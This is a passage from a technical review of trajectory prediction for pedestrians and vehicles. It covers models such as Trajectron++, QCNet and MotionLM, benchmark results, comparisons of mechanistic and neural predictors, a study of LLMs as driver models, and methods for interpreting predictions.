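When Deo and Trivedi had their LSTM model predict a separate distribution of paths for each manoeuvre, its error after 5 s rose from 4.37 to 4.52 m, because they scored only the most probable manoeuvre. But the recorded tracks became more probable under the model, and the negative log-likelihood fell from 4.51 to 4.22. They note that squared error favours models that average the possible manoeuvres.

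### Trajectron++

Pedestrians have no standard list of manoeuvres. Trajectron++, the model of Salzmann and colleagues, lets the network form its own 25 categories $z$ during training:

$$p(Y\mid X)=\sum_{z=1}^{25}p(Y\mid X,z)\,p(z\mid X)$$

During training, a helper network receives the true future and estimates its category, while the main network learns to estimate the category from the past alone. The loss penalizes disagreement between the two estimates, and another term rewards categories that carry information about the scene. In the encounter, some categories might come to represent crossing and others waiting. Salzmann and colleagues suggest sampling trajectories from each category to see which behaviour it represents.

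Trajectron++ represents the scene as a graph, with a link from one road user to another if the first is within the second's range of perception. The range depends on the type of road user, since drivers look much further ahead than pedestrians. If it were 60 m for drivers and 30 m for pedestrians, the encounter would begin with a link from the pedestrian to the driver but not the reverse. LSTMs encode each road user's history and the influence of neighbours, and another network encodes the map. In one pedestrian scene, adding the map cut the share of forecasts that ran into obstacles from 4.6% to 1.0%.

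The model predicts a pedestrian's velocity, or a vehicle's acceleration and steering rate, and computes positions from these. Its simple vehicle equations prevent a predicted car from sliding sideways, so part of this data-driven model is mechanistic.

Trajectron++ can also take the autonomous vehicle's own plan as an input. A developer could enter "hold speed" and then "brake" and compare the forecasts for the pedestrian. This would show whether braking and crossing tend to occur together in the recordings, but not which one causes the other, because drivers often brake after someone has stepped out.

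### Attention

Grids and perception ranges decide in advance who can matter. Attention lets the network calculate it for each scene. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the Transformer, a network built mainly from attention layers, gives the formula

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The query $Q$ comes from the road user whose movement the network is forecasting. Every other element of the scene supplies a key $K$, which the network compares with the query, and a value $V$, the information it can pass on. The product $QK^\top$ measures how well each key matches the query. Dividing these scores by the square root of the key length $d_k$ stops them from growing because the keys are long. The softmax function then turns them into positive weights that sum to 1.

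For example, the pedestrian's query might score 2 against the approaching car, 1 against a zebra crossing, 0.5 against a parked van and 0 against someone walking away. The weights are then 58%, 21%, 13% and 8%, and the pedestrian's updated description is the weighted average of the four values. The scores are learned, because training adjusts the matrices that produce queries, keys and values to improve the forecasts. Cars, lanes and crossings can all supply keys, so one mechanism handles both road users and the map.

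### QCNet

*Query-Centric Trajectory Prediction* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes QCNet, a Transformer with about 7.6 million parameters that many later papers use as a baseline. Most earlier predictors centred the scene on the road user being predicted and had to recompute everything when that road user moved. QCNet gives every lane, every crossing and each past moment of each road user its own coordinate frame. For each pair of these elements, attention receives the distance, direction, difference in heading and time gap. For the pedestrian and the car at the start of the encounter, these are 50 m, the direction of the car relative to the way the pedestrian faces, 90° and 0 s.

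These numbers stay the same if the whole map shifts or rotates, so the software can reuse earlier results and process only the newest sensor frame. In a scene with 190 road users and 169 map elements, this cut the time to encode the scene from 82 to 13 ms.

The encoder applies attention first to the road user's own past, then to map elements within 50 m, and then to other road users within 50 m. The car in the encounter is right at that limit. The decoder starts with six queries, one per trajectory. The queries attend to the encoded scene and to each other, and attending to each other makes the six trajectories more diverse. Each query predicts 6 s of movement in three 2 s segments, attending to the scene again before each new segment. Another stage corrects the complete trajectories and assigns their probabilities. On Argoverse 2, a large set of recordings from six cities, predicting in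 2 s segments lowered the minimum final displacement error from 1.47 to 1.40 m, and the correction stage lowered it to 1.27 m.

QCNet describes the future of a road user as a mixture of $K$ trajectories:

$$f(p_1,\dots,p_{T})=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{Laplace}\big(p_t\mid\mu_{t,k},\,b_{t,k}\big)$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the probability of trajectory $k$, $\mu_{t,k}$ is its position at step $t$ and $b_{t,k}$ is its uncertainty. For each coordinate, the negative logarithm of the Laplace density is $|p-\mu|/b+\log 2b$. A larger $b$ shrinks the first term but increases the second, so the loss is lowest when the uncertainty matches the network's typical error. The total loss is $\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{propose}}+\mathcal L_{\text{refine}}+\lambda\mathcal L_{\text{cls}}$, with terms for the initial trajectories, the corrected trajectories and the probabilities.

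The position terms use a winner-take-all rule, which adjusts only the predicted trajectory closest to the recording. If one trajectory initially ends near the far kerb and another near the pedestrian's current position, recordings of people crossing train the first and those of people waiting train the second. Both trajectories' position errors can fall to zero, and the probability term moves each trajectory's probability towards one half.

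### When the forecasts collapse

The winner-take-all rule can also fail. Suppose that after 2.5 s one trajectory is at 1.5 m and the other is at 6 m, beyond the far kerb. The first is closer both to the people who waited and to those who crossed, so it wins every time. It drifts to 1.75 m, in the middle of the lane, and stays there, while the other is never trained. Researchers call failures of this kind mode collapse. More often, several trajectories become near copies of each other.

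*Mode-as-Sequence* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the recordings, which contain only one of the futures that could have followed. Its network, ModeSeq, produces trajectories one after another, each depending on those before it. If the first has the pedestrian crossing, the next can have the pedestrian waiting. In training, the earliest trajectory that matches the recording counts as the match, and the network learns to use the rest for other futures. This also encourages the network to put likely futures first. A faster version computes all the trajectories at once, using attention that lets each one draw only on those earlier in the order.

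Forecasting two road users separately can also overstate the chance that both go at once. If the pedestrian has a 50% chance of crossing and the driver a 50% chance of going first, treating the two as independent gives a 25% chance that both go. In reality this almost never happens, because each is watching the other. *QCNeXt* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2023) extends QCNet so that each of its six outputs is a future for the whole scene, with a single probability. The winner-take-all rule then picks the best of the six. In scenes where only one road user was scored, QCNeXt had a slightly lower minimum final displacement error than QCNet (1.24 against 1.28 m), although researchers had expected joint prediction to reduce accuracy.

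However, scoring whole scenes can bring back the collapse. *IMR* (2026) finds that picking a winner for each road user gives diverse trajectories of the wrong length, while picking a winning scene can leave no trajectory near the true one. Its loss combines the two approaches and improves on QCNeXt's main score by 0.06.

### Movement as a sequence of tokens

A language model generates text one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. A movement model can work the same way if researchers divide movement into a fixed set of short steps. MotionLM, a 2023 model, carries the idea in its subtitle, "Multi-agent motion forecasting as language modeling". The probability of a whole future is then a product:

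$$p(a_1,\dots,a_T\mid c)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(a_t\mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},c)$$

Here $c$ is the scene so far and $a_t$ contains the tokens of all road users at step $t$. The loss is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded token.

A hypothetical vocabulary for a pedestrian's half-second steps has four tokens: stand still, shuffle forward 0.35 m, walk 0.7 m and run 1.5 m. If half of the recorded pedestrians stand and half walk, the model minimizes its loss by giving each of those two tokens a probability of one half. The shuffle is the average of the two, but it gets almost no probability because nobody in the recordings does it, so the model avoids the averaging problem without a winner-take-all rule.

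Sampling movement one step at a time also produces a range of starting times. If the pedestrian has an 80% chance of standing still at each step, about half (0.8³ = 51%) will still be at the kerb after three steps (1.5 s), and the others will have left at different moments. Six fixed trajectories can't represent this range nearly as well.

This structure makes it easy to turn a predictor into an agent. In a test, the simulator replaces the car's predicted tokens with the actual movement of the vehicle under test. If that vehicle brakes, the braking becomes part of the sequence and affects the model's next probabilities for the pedestrian. Waymo's *Sim Agents* simulation benchmark requires 32 futures per scene, generated step by step in this way, and uses the same recordings as the company's prediction benchmark.

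A predictor like QCNet can also run in a closed loop if the simulator queries it at every step and uses only the beginning of each forecast. But winner-take-all training rewards the model for covering what might happen with six trajectories. A simulator needs to sample each behaviour about as often as people do it, which is closer to what token models learn.

Generating movement in steps lets small errors build up, as in any closed-loop test. A pedestrian who drifts a few centimetres off course at each step may end up on the edge of the traffic lane, where the recordings contain few people and the next prediction is likely to be worse. *MoCAR* (2026) partly addresses this by rebuilding the local map and the links to other road users around each predicted position, so that the network uses the road user's new surroundings. It represents each step as a code of 24 numbers rather than an entry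 from a fixed vocabulary.

### Current benchmark scores

Waymo's *Interaction Prediction*, one of the two main public benchmarks, gives predictors 1 s of history and requires them to forecast the joint movement of two interacting road users over the next 8 s. The fast version of ModeSeq won this challenge in 2025. According to Waymo's *Challenges*, the company is not holding formal challenges in 2026, but its leaderboards remain open.

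In Argoverse 2, models receive 5 s of history and predict the next 6 s with up to six trajectories. Besides minADE and minFDE, the benchmark reports the miss rate, the share of cases where even the best trajectory ends more than 2 m from the true position. Its main ranking score, b-minFDE, adds $(1-\pi)^2$ to minFDE, where $\pi$ is the probability the model assigned to its best trajectory. The table shows test results for a single road user. An ensemble combines the forecasts of several trained networks. *Pivot-Centric Trajectory Prediction* (2026) adds a module to QCNet that predicts intermediate points first.

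| Model | minADE (m) | minFDE (m) | Miss rate | b-minFDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet, 2023 | 0.65 | 1.29 | 16% | 1.91 |
| QCNet, 2023, ensemble | 0.62 | 1.19 | 14% | 1.78 |
| QCNet, 2026 submission | 0.636 | 1.241 | 15.4% | 1.861 |
| QCNet with the added module, 2026 | 0.630 | 1.235 | 15.2% | 1.854 |

The added module improves minADE and minFDE by 6 mm each. *Pivot-Centric Trajectory Prediction* presents the result as better than all published work without ensembles, although *DONUT* (2025), a step-by-step model, had already claimed the best published b-minFDE. In October 2026, *MoCAR* still treats *DONUT* as the standard to match.

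The forecast horizon affects error far more than these refinements do. Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025), in *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, retrained QCNet on both datasets with the same 5 s of history and a 4.1 s forecast. Its minFDE was 0.70 m on each, a little over half the minFDE it scores on Argoverse 2 at 6 s.

The b-minFDE scores also show that the models rank their own forecasts poorly. In the 2026 submission, the penalty for probability averages 1.861 − 1.241 = 0.62, which corresponds to a probability of about 21% for the best trajectory. Spreading the probability evenly over six trajectories would give 17%. Some of the six may be close to each other and share the probability of one behaviour, but a planner still has little basis for choosing which forecast to prepare for. In 2023, QCNet's single most probable trajectory was 4.30 m off after 6 s, more than the width of the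 lane that the pedestrian wants to cross.

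## Which kind of model predicts people more accurately?

Public benchmarks mostly compare neural predictors with one another, but some researchers have tested mechanistic and data-driven models on the same recordings. Neither kind was consistently more accurate in these tests. The results depend on how much information the models receive, how the researchers choose the test cases and what they count as an error.

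### The Commotions model against Trajectron++

Schumann and colleagues compared the Commotions model, which simulates how two road users perceive, predict and decide, with Trajectron++ and logistic regression. The logistic regression uses a weighted sum of a few inputs to estimate the probability that a driver accepts a gap.

The Commotions model covers only two straight paths that cross, so the researchers adapted it to real traffic. They measured how far each vehicle still had to travel to the contested space and treated these distances as positions on two straight roads. They also made the program about 10,000 times faster. For each encounter, they ran repeated simulations and used the share in which the driver accepted the gap as the predicted probability of acceptance.

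The test used three datasets. L-GAP contains the simulated left turns of Zgonnikov and colleagues, rounD contains drone recordings of German roundabouts, and UDISS comes from a simulated crossroads. The researchers trained and tested the models 11 times on each dataset. They divided the encounters at random ten times, and the eleventh time they filled the test set with the least intuitive decisions, the smallest gaps drivers accepted and the largest they rejected. For pedestrians crossing a road, this "critical" split would test the models on someone who stepped out in front of a car 2 s away, or who let a car 8 s away go first.

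The researchers scored trajectories by average displacement error (ADE) and decisions by two other measures. The first, AUC, is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen accepted gap a higher chance of acceptance than a randomly chosen rejected one. The second is the share of rejected gaps that a model correctly classifies when it is set cautiously enough to miss no accepted gap, measured at the last moment when a forecast could still change the other vehicle's plan.

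On the random splits of rounD, the Commotions model had an average ADE of 1.08 m, compared with 1.43 m for Trajectron++ and 1.33 m for logistic regression. The table gives the number of comparisons, across all three datasets, in which the Commotions model did significantly better or worse than the other model.

| Rival and measure | Comparisons | Random splits | Critical split |
|---|---|---|---|
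| Trajectron++, ADE | 3 | 3 better, 0 worse | 0 better, 0 worse |
| Trajectron++, decisions | 8 | 1 better, 2 worse | 0 better, 2 worse |
| Logistic regression, ADE | 3 | 2 better, 0 worse | 2 better, 0 worse |
| Logistic regression, decisions | 8 | 1 better, 2 worse | 6 better, 0 worse |

The Commotions model clearly produced better trajectories on ordinary encounters, but it was no better at predicting who would go first. On the critical split, it was much more reliable than logistic regression but lost its advantage over Trajectron++, even though researchers most expect cognitive theory to help with unusual decisions.

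### Was the comparison fair?

The Commotions model does not produce a path through a real roundabout, so Schumann and colleagues used Trajectron++ to generate one. They trained one copy of the network on accepted gaps and another on rejected gaps, then weighted the two networks' forecasts by the Commotions model's probability of each outcome. The 1.08 m error therefore comes from a cognitive model combined with two neural networks, while the 1.43 m error comes from a single network.

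Logistic regression, converted the same way, also beat Trajectron++ alone on rounD, by 0.10 m. This suggests that part of the gain comes from separating the decision from the movement, which works with any model of the decision. The further 0.25 m is better evidence for the Commotions model. The researchers think it comes from the model's forecast of when the driver will go, which helps discard implausible trajectories.

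The researchers also restricted Trajectron++ to two vehicles and two time steps, because the Commotions model can handle no more. Trajectron++ can normally use a longer history, a map and everyone nearby, and at a busy roundabout whether a gap is usable often depends on a third car. However, Trajectron++ received positions in two dimensions, while the Commotions model received only distances along a path. To check whether this mattered, the researchers tested logistic regression with each kind of input. On the random splits of L-GAP and rounD, it did significantly better with two-dimensional input in three of eight comparisons and never worse. The test is fair in that all the models received little information, but a real vehicle has much more, and Trajectron++ could use it while the Commotions model could not.

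The researchers chose their Commotions versions from 16 candidates by comparing scores on the same test sets, which slightly favours the model. The chosen versions simulate only the driver who has to decide and assume that the other car keeps its speed. Versions in which both drivers react did significantly better in 7% of comparisons on the critical split and significantly worse in 22%. Markkula and colleagues could reproduce short-stopping only with a driver who anticipates the pedestrian's reaction, so a mechanism can be essential for explaining a behaviour without improving average prediction accuracy.

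### Pedestrians and a yielding car

Tian, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Interacting with Yielding Vehicles*, compared a new perceptual model with the evidence accumulation model of Pekkanen and colleagues and a neural network. In the perceptual model, a pedestrian first makes a quick decision based on how fast the car's image grows on the retina. For a car of width $w$ at distance $Z$ and speed $v$, the growth rate and the fitted probability of crossing are

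$$\dot\theta=\frac{wv}{Z^2+w^2/4},\qquad P(\text{cross})=\frac{1}{1+e^{10.34+2.25\ln\dot\theta}}$$

When a car 1.95 m wide is 50 m away and travelling at 50 km/h, its image grows at 0.011 radians per second, and the model predicts that 46% of pedestrians cross immediately. A car of the same width 30 m away at 30 km/h has the same TTA, but its image grows at 0.018 radians per second, and the model predicts that 21% cross immediately. The model thus accounts for people accepting a gap of the same TTA more often when the car is faster.

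Pedestrians who don't cross at once wait until they notice the car braking. The model represents this with a second visual cue, the rate at which the apparent time to collision changes. This rate is −1 when the car keeps its speed, and above −0.5 the braking is strong enough to stop the car in time. Tian and colleagues found that a threshold of −0.44 best fitted the data, close to the theoretical −0.5. Above the threshold, the pedestrian reconsiders repeatedly and becomes more likely to cross as the car slows.

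The data came from 60 people who crossed in front of a yielding car in the Leeds pedestrian simulator, in 12 combinations of speed and time gap. Tian and colleagues tested statistically whether each model's crossing times could have come from the same distribution as the real ones. The perceptual model passed in 10 of the 12 combinations, and the other two models in 2 each. Those two predicted too many crossings while the car was braking but still moving fast. The perceptual model did worst with cars at 25 mph (40 km/h) and gaps of 2 or 3 s, where real pedestrians were bolder than it predicted, perhaps because they take a slow car as a sign that the driver will yield.

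The result is only limited evidence for mechanistic models, even though the perceptual model has nine parameters and the network has 3,169. Tian and colleagues describe no test on held-out trials. They took the evidence accumulation model's parameters from the earlier study, where the same values also had to fit trials in which the car signalled to the pedestrian. They built a basic network for the comparison, and its prediction at each moment depends only on the car's current motion. The two mechanistic models also differed from each other about as much as the better one differed from the network, so the quality of a particular model matters at least as much as whether it is mechanistic or data-driven.

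### What the extra inputs contribute

Zhang, Kalantari and colleagues (2023), in *Cross or Wait?*, found the opposite ranking when they compared a neural network with logistic regression. They used 1,279 encounters between 32 pairs of people in linked simulators, from the experiment that Markkula and colleagues had used to test the Commotions model. Both models predicted whether the pedestrian would cross first. At zebra crossings, where most pedestrians crossed first, both were right about 91% of the time. Elsewhere, the network was right in 89% of cases and logistic regression in 80%.

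The models' inputs included the age and gender of both people and their questionnaire scores for sensation seeking and social value orientation, which an approaching car cannot know. Zhang and colleagues therefore also trained the models on fewer inputs:

| Inputs | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| All | 85.9% | 90.2% |
| Without questionnaire scores | 85.8% | 88.4% |
| Only TTA, waiting time and type of crossing | 85.5% | 85.7% |

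When limited to the three inputs that a vehicle could realistically estimate, the network lost its advantage. The performance of logistic regression barely changed because it already relied on those three.

Even the network's advantage with all inputs may not carry over to new people. Zhang and colleagues assigned trials to training and test sets at random, so nearly every pair of participants would have appeared in both. They left out the pair's identity because a vehicle will rarely meet the same two people again, but the inputs included two ages, two genders and four questionnaire scores. These are almost enough to identify a pair, so the network could have learned how particular pairs behaved.

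Markkula co-authored this study and those of Schumann and Tian, and much of the data comes from Leeds simulators, so the three studies are not independent.

### When constant velocity beat neural networks

In *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019) compared neural networks with the simplest mechanistic model. They used ETH and UCY, two sets of recordings with 1,950 pedestrians in five places, including a university campus and a shopping street. Each model was given 3.2 s of a pedestrian's path and predicted the next 4.8 s, always in a place left out of its training data.

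The constant velocity model had a mean average displacement error (ADE) of 0.39 m, compared with 0.44 m and 0.45 m for the two best networks that made a single forecast. Another version of the model draws 20 random walking directions around the current one. Scored on the best of the 20, it had an ADE of 0.28 m, compared with 0.32 m for a leading generative network.

Schöller and colleagues then looked for the reasons. In one of the five places, outside a hotel, most people walked up and down the image, but in the other four they mostly walked across it, so networks trained on those four were biased toward predicting sideways movement. A simple network's error at the hotel fell from 1.59 m to 0.30 m when the researchers gave it relative movements and randomly rotated the training tracks. The constant-velocity model, which needs no training, had an error of 0.27 m.

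Longer histories did not help either, as networks given only the latest movement did as well as those given all seven. Adding information about the 12 nearest neighbours made the forecasts worse, and even the neighbours' true future positions did not improve them. The researchers concluded that interactions between pedestrians were either unpredictable or too rare to affect the average error. They expected that encounters between pedestrians and vehicles might be more predictable.

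Neural networks have since become more accurate than the constant-velocity model on these recordings. *TrajEvo* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2025) lists results for many models, including rules that a language model wrote and repeatedly revised according to how well they predicted the training data. It scores each model that predicts several trajectories on the most accurate of 20.

| Model | ADE (m) | FDE (m) |
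|---|---|---|
| Social force | 1.06 | 1.90 |
| Constant velocity | 0.52 | 1.15 |
| Constant velocity with random directions | 0.47 | 1.02 |
| Rules written by a language model | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Trajectron++, 2020 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| MoFlow, a 2025 network | 0.20 | 0.32 |

Plain constant velocity has an error of 0.52 m in this paper and 0.39 m in Schöller and colleagues' paper, on the same five places, so only comparisons within one paper are reliable. In this paper, the best network's error is less than half that of constant velocity with random directions. The social force model does worse than constant velocity, which shows that adding a mechanism can reduce accuracy when it represents the wrong thing or has badly chosen parameters. The language model's rules beat the networks on a dataset that none of the models had trained on, so the networks' lead also depends on familiar surroundings.

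Networks that make a single forecast have also improved. *Real-Time Human Trajectory Prediction from RGB-D for Mobile Robots Using Bi-Mamba* (2026) reports an ADE of 0.29 m on the same recordings. Its forecasts match the paths of people who walk straight, but when someone turns sharply, the network predicts a gentler curve, as single forecasts typically do.

Both the old result and the new ones are weak evidence about the encounter at the kerb. The constant-velocity model does so well because most people in these recordings are already walking and keep walking, whereas the pedestrian at the kerb is standing still.

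### What a low error can hide

Srinivasan and colleagues asked whether models with lower errors also behave more like people. They trained three models on the NGSIM motorway recordings. The first was Deo and Trivedi's LSTM network. The second, IPBT, uses neural networks to combine candidate paths, then adjusts the forecasts to account for possible collisions. The third, BIP-KM, infers each driver's goal and, without considering other vehicles, computes a path to it from physical equations, so it is closer to a mechanistic model than to a neural network.

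The researchers looked for three patterns in both the real traffic and the forecasts. When a car joins the motorway, the vehicle that would reach the merge point first usually goes first. Drivers already on the motorway may change lanes to make room for it. Drivers also tend to move to a faster lane when they are catching up with the car in front.

| Model | Error after 1 s | Error after 5 s | Leading vehicle merges first | More lane changes to make room | More lane changes when catching up (US 101) |
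|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.57 m | 4.49 m | Yes | No | Largely |
| IPBT | 1.16 m | 5.62 m | Yes | No | No |
| BIP-KM | 0.59 m | 6.21 m | Yes | No | Largely |

The errors are root mean squared errors. All three models matched the first pattern almost perfectly. BIP-KM ignores other vehicles, so a model can evidently pass this test by continuing each vehicle's motion, without representing interaction. On I-80, a more congested motorway, all three models largely failed to reproduce how often drivers changed lanes when catching up.

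The evidence on making room is weaker than it looks. Srinivasan and colleagues compared lane changes with and without a conflict on two motorways at five points in time before the merge. Real drivers behaved significantly differently in only one of the ten comparisons, on US 101 five seconds before the merge (p = 0.037). Ten independent tests would produce at least one significant result by chance about 40% of the time. The models did not reproduce this difference, but it may be due to chance.

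A more robust finding is that the LSTM network had the lowest error at every horizon but predicted the fewest lane changes near merges on both motorways. If one driver in 20 changes lanes within 5 s and lanes are 3.7 m wide, a model that never predicts a lane change adds 0.05 × 3.7² = 0.7 m² to its mean squared error. The network's total is 4.49² = 20.2 m², so predicting every lane change perfectly would lower its error only from 4.49 to about 4.41 m. Most of the error comes from misjudging how far cars travel along the road, so a model can improve its score much more by predicting that distance accurately.

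Srinivasan and colleagues used only each model's most likely trajectory. This exaggerates the problem, because a model that correctly gives each driver a 5% chance of changing lanes will never show a lane change in its most likely trajectory. The same choice affects their count of near-collisions, in which a forecast came within 0.3 m of another vehicle. These were rare, but more common in the models' forecasts than among real drivers. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths and could not move out of the way, so forecasts that are several metres off will sometimes overlap with a neighbour in dense traffic.

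### Language models in a merging task

A model's average results can also resemble people's when its behaviour does not. *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* (Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov, 2026) tested two language models, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the merging task that Siebinga and colleagues had given to pairs of people. Once per simulated second, each driver received a written description of the situation and replied with an acceleration plan. Neither model was trained on the task, and both date from 2025, so newer models may perform differently.

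| | People | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended in a collision | 2.8% | 0% | 25.5% |
| Average gap at the merge point | 3.85 m | 9.28 m | 3.84 m |
| Runs in which both drivers clearly changed speed | 53% | 95% | 43% |

Gemini's average gap was within a centimetre of the human average, but it crashed nine times as often. The average gap excludes runs that ended in a collision. o3 avoided every collision by leaving more than twice the human gap, and both of its drivers nearly always adjusted their speed, whereas people often leave this to one driver.

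Like people, o3 and Gemini were more likely to go first when they had a larger head start. But for the same projected head start, people are less likely to go first when they are the faster driver. Gemini was more likely to, and o3 showed no significant effect of speed. When Mohammad and colleagues stopped reminding o3 of its previous plan, it reproduced the human response to speed. The same change did not help Gemini, and its speed stopped changing in the steady steps typical of human drivers.

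The mechanistic model of Siebinga and colleagues came much closer to the human collision rate than the language models did, but its developers had tuned it partly to these data, while the language models received only written instructions.

### When does a low displacement error mean a good model?

Displacement error gives every metre equal weight, but the outcome of an encounter may depend on a few centimetres in one direction or a few tenths of a second. Suppose the pedestrian at the kerb sets off after 0.9 s and takes 2.5 s to cross, clearing the lane at 3.4 s, just before the car arrives at 3.6 s. One model predicts the right starting time but has the pedestrian drift sideways along the road at 0.4 m/s. Its errors after one, two and three seconds are 0.04, 0.44 and 0.84 m, an ADE of 0.44 m. Another model gets the direction right but has the pedestrian set off 0.4 s too late. Its ADE is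 slightly lower, at 0.42 m, but it wrongly predicts that the pedestrian will still be in the lane when the car arrives.

Selecting models by displacement error can favor models that are worse at predicting decisions. Schumann and colleagues fitted the Commotions model in two ways, one of which rewarded more varied predictions. On the random splits, the version without this reward had a significantly lower average displacement error in 79% of comparisons. The version with the reward was significantly better on the decision measures in 52% of comparisons and never significantly worse. Varied predictions raise the average error because the trajectories are more spread out, but they better represent what a driver might do.

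A low displacement error is good evidence of accurate prediction when only one outcome is likely, such as when a car follows another in steady traffic. It is also informative when researchers score contested encounters separately and the error is small compared with the margin that decides the outcome. That margin is about a lane's width for predicting whether someone crosses, but only 0.3 m, or 0.2 s of walking, for the pedestrian who sets off after 0.9 s. When several outcomes are possible, the model also needs realistic probabilities for each, which a best-of-20 score does not measure.

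## What makes a model interpretable, and does interpretability cost accuracy?

An error score measures how far a forecast missed, but engineers also want to know why it missed. Researchers call a model interpretable when people can find out the reason, but they use the word in at least four different senses.

### Four meanings of "interpretable"

Some models have parameters with units and a meaning, such as a pedestrian's critical gap of 4 s or walking speed of 1.4 m/s, which anyone can compare with recorded crossings. A weight inside a neural network has no unit, and changing it alters many forecasts slightly.

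Some models also let a person trace a decision step by step. In the roundabout model of Sun and colleagues, a driver estimates the probability that the other car will give way from the two cars' arrival times:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,t_{\text{own}}-t_{\text{other}}}}$$

A driver 2 s from the conflict point, facing a car 3.6 s away, puts this probability at 83%. The model then distorts the probability following prospect theory, uses it to weight the payoffs and compares going with waiting. Tracing these steps can expose mistakes that nobody could find by reading a neural network's parameters. For example, in the published formula, the weight for the other car giving way multiplies the payoff for the case in which it does not, which looks like a mistake.

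People also call a model interpretable if they can use it to answer "what if" questions reliably. Suppose the car were travelling at 30 km/h instead of 50. Its TTA from 50 m away would be 6 s, so the model predicts that a pedestrian with a critical gap of 4 s would cross instead of waiting. This prediction is easy to compute but sometimes wrong, because the model depends only on TTA, while real pedestrians also judge by distance.

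A neural predictor also produces a prediction when someone edits its input, but it may predict that any slow car is about to yield, because slowing and yielding went together in the recordings it was trained on. Rahmani and colleagues list validity under this kind of intervention among the requirements that earlier surveys of traffic simulation did not address. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) tests it in driving models. In one question, a pedestrian steps off the far kerb onto a crosswalk in the path of the turning car, and the model must give the car's positions for the next 3 s.

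Finally, researchers can add an explanation to an opaque model after building it. For the encounter at the kerb, the explanation might be a list that attributes most of the forecast to the pedestrian's own movement and the rest to the approaching car. Because the explanation comes from a separate calculation about the model, it can be wrong even when the forecast is right.

Engineers, crash investigators and regulators need different things from this list. An engineer whose predictor keeps missing pedestrians who step out needs to find the fault, and even a partial explanation can suggest where to look. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) cites a survey which found that organisations often used explanations only internally, for troubleshooting. A crash investigator has to trace one decision and work out whether the car would have stopped if it had slowed a second earlier, so an explanation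 that is right on average is of little use. A regulator sets requirements for many vehicles in advance, and can write a reaction time in seconds into a rule that manufacturers can then dispute.

### Do predictors use the other road users?

Trajectron++ and many similar networks have a component for taking neighbours into account. Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *You Mostly Walk Alone*, tested whether the networks actually use it. They relied on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing the credit for a joint result:

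$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\Big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\Big)$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, and $v(S)$ is the network's error when it receives only the inputs in $S$. The formula averages the change in error from adding input $i$ over every order in which the inputs could be added.

Suppose the forecast for the pedestrian at the kerb is off by 1.0 m when the network ignores everyone else, 0.6 m when it receives the approaching car, 1.1 m when it receives a parked van and 0.8 m when it receives both. The car lowers the error by 0.4 m if the network receives it first and by 0.3 m if the network receives it after the van, so its Shapley value, the average of the two changes, is −0.35 m. The van's is +0.15 m, so it makes the forecast worse.

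Makansi and colleagues tested how much neighbours contribute to a network's forecast of a road user's path by cutting the neighbours' links to that road user. In each case, they compared the contribution of the most helpful neighbour with that of a random stranger they had added to the scene. The most helpful neighbour contributed almost nothing, about as much as the stranger, on the ETH and UCY pedestrian recordings, on drone recordings of a university campus, and on nuScenes, a set of driving recordings from Boston and Singapore. Neighbours did matter on recordings of professional basketball, where players constantly react to each other.

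In *Super Agents and Confounders*, Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis with newer networks and calculated a value for every neighbour. The table combines results from the two studies. Errors are average displacement errors for the best of several forecasts. The studies used different settings, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Network and recordings | All neighbours | No neighbours | Only neighbours that helped |
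|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, ETH and UCY | 0.30 | 0.31 | – |
| Trajectron++, nuScenes | 0.49 | 0.49 | – |
| Trajectron++, basketball | 4.86 | 6.62 | – |
| QEANet, nuScenes | 1.05 | 1.12 | 0.96 |
| MTR, Waymo | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.70 |

The newer networks do use neighbours, since removing them raises the error by 6% for QEANet and by 28% for MTR. But Jost and colleagues found that a few neighbours improve QEANet's forecasts while many others make them worse, so the two effects nearly cancel. The last column overstates how much a better network could gain, because the researchers identified the helpful neighbours by checking the forecasts against what happened. Discarding whatever turned out to hurt would lower the error even if neighbours affected the forecast at random.

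Jost and colleagues also trained QEANet five times on the same recordings, changing only the random starting point. Each copy was consistent about which neighbours helped its predictions, but the copies agreed with each other barely more often than chance. A crash investigator who ran this analysis on one copy could get a perfectly accurate account of that copy, but a second copy with the same average error would yield a different account.

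The networks also react to road users who should not matter. For *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022), five people per scene marked every road user who could have influenced the driving of a Waymo car. Those marked by at least one person counted as relevant, and they made up only 13% of road users on average. Deleting the rest should have made no difference, but it changed the error in forecasting the car's path by 25 to 38% of its original size, up or down. The most accurate network was not necessarily the most stable. Part of the change may occur because a street without its parked cars looks unlike anything in the training data. In the newer study, MTR's error changed by 13% when the researchers deleted the irrelevant road users and by 62% when they deleted the relevant ones, so MTR distinguishes between them to some extent.

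### Do attention weights explain a forecast?

A transformer calculates how much weight each element of the scene receives, but these weights can be misleading as an explanation because the network multiplies each one by a value before adding the results. In the earlier example, the pedestrian's query gave 58% to the car and 21% to a zebra crossing. If the car's value is 0.1 and the crossing's is 1.0, the car adds 0.06 to the pedestrian's description and the crossing adds 0.21, more than three times as much. Further layers then mix the results again.

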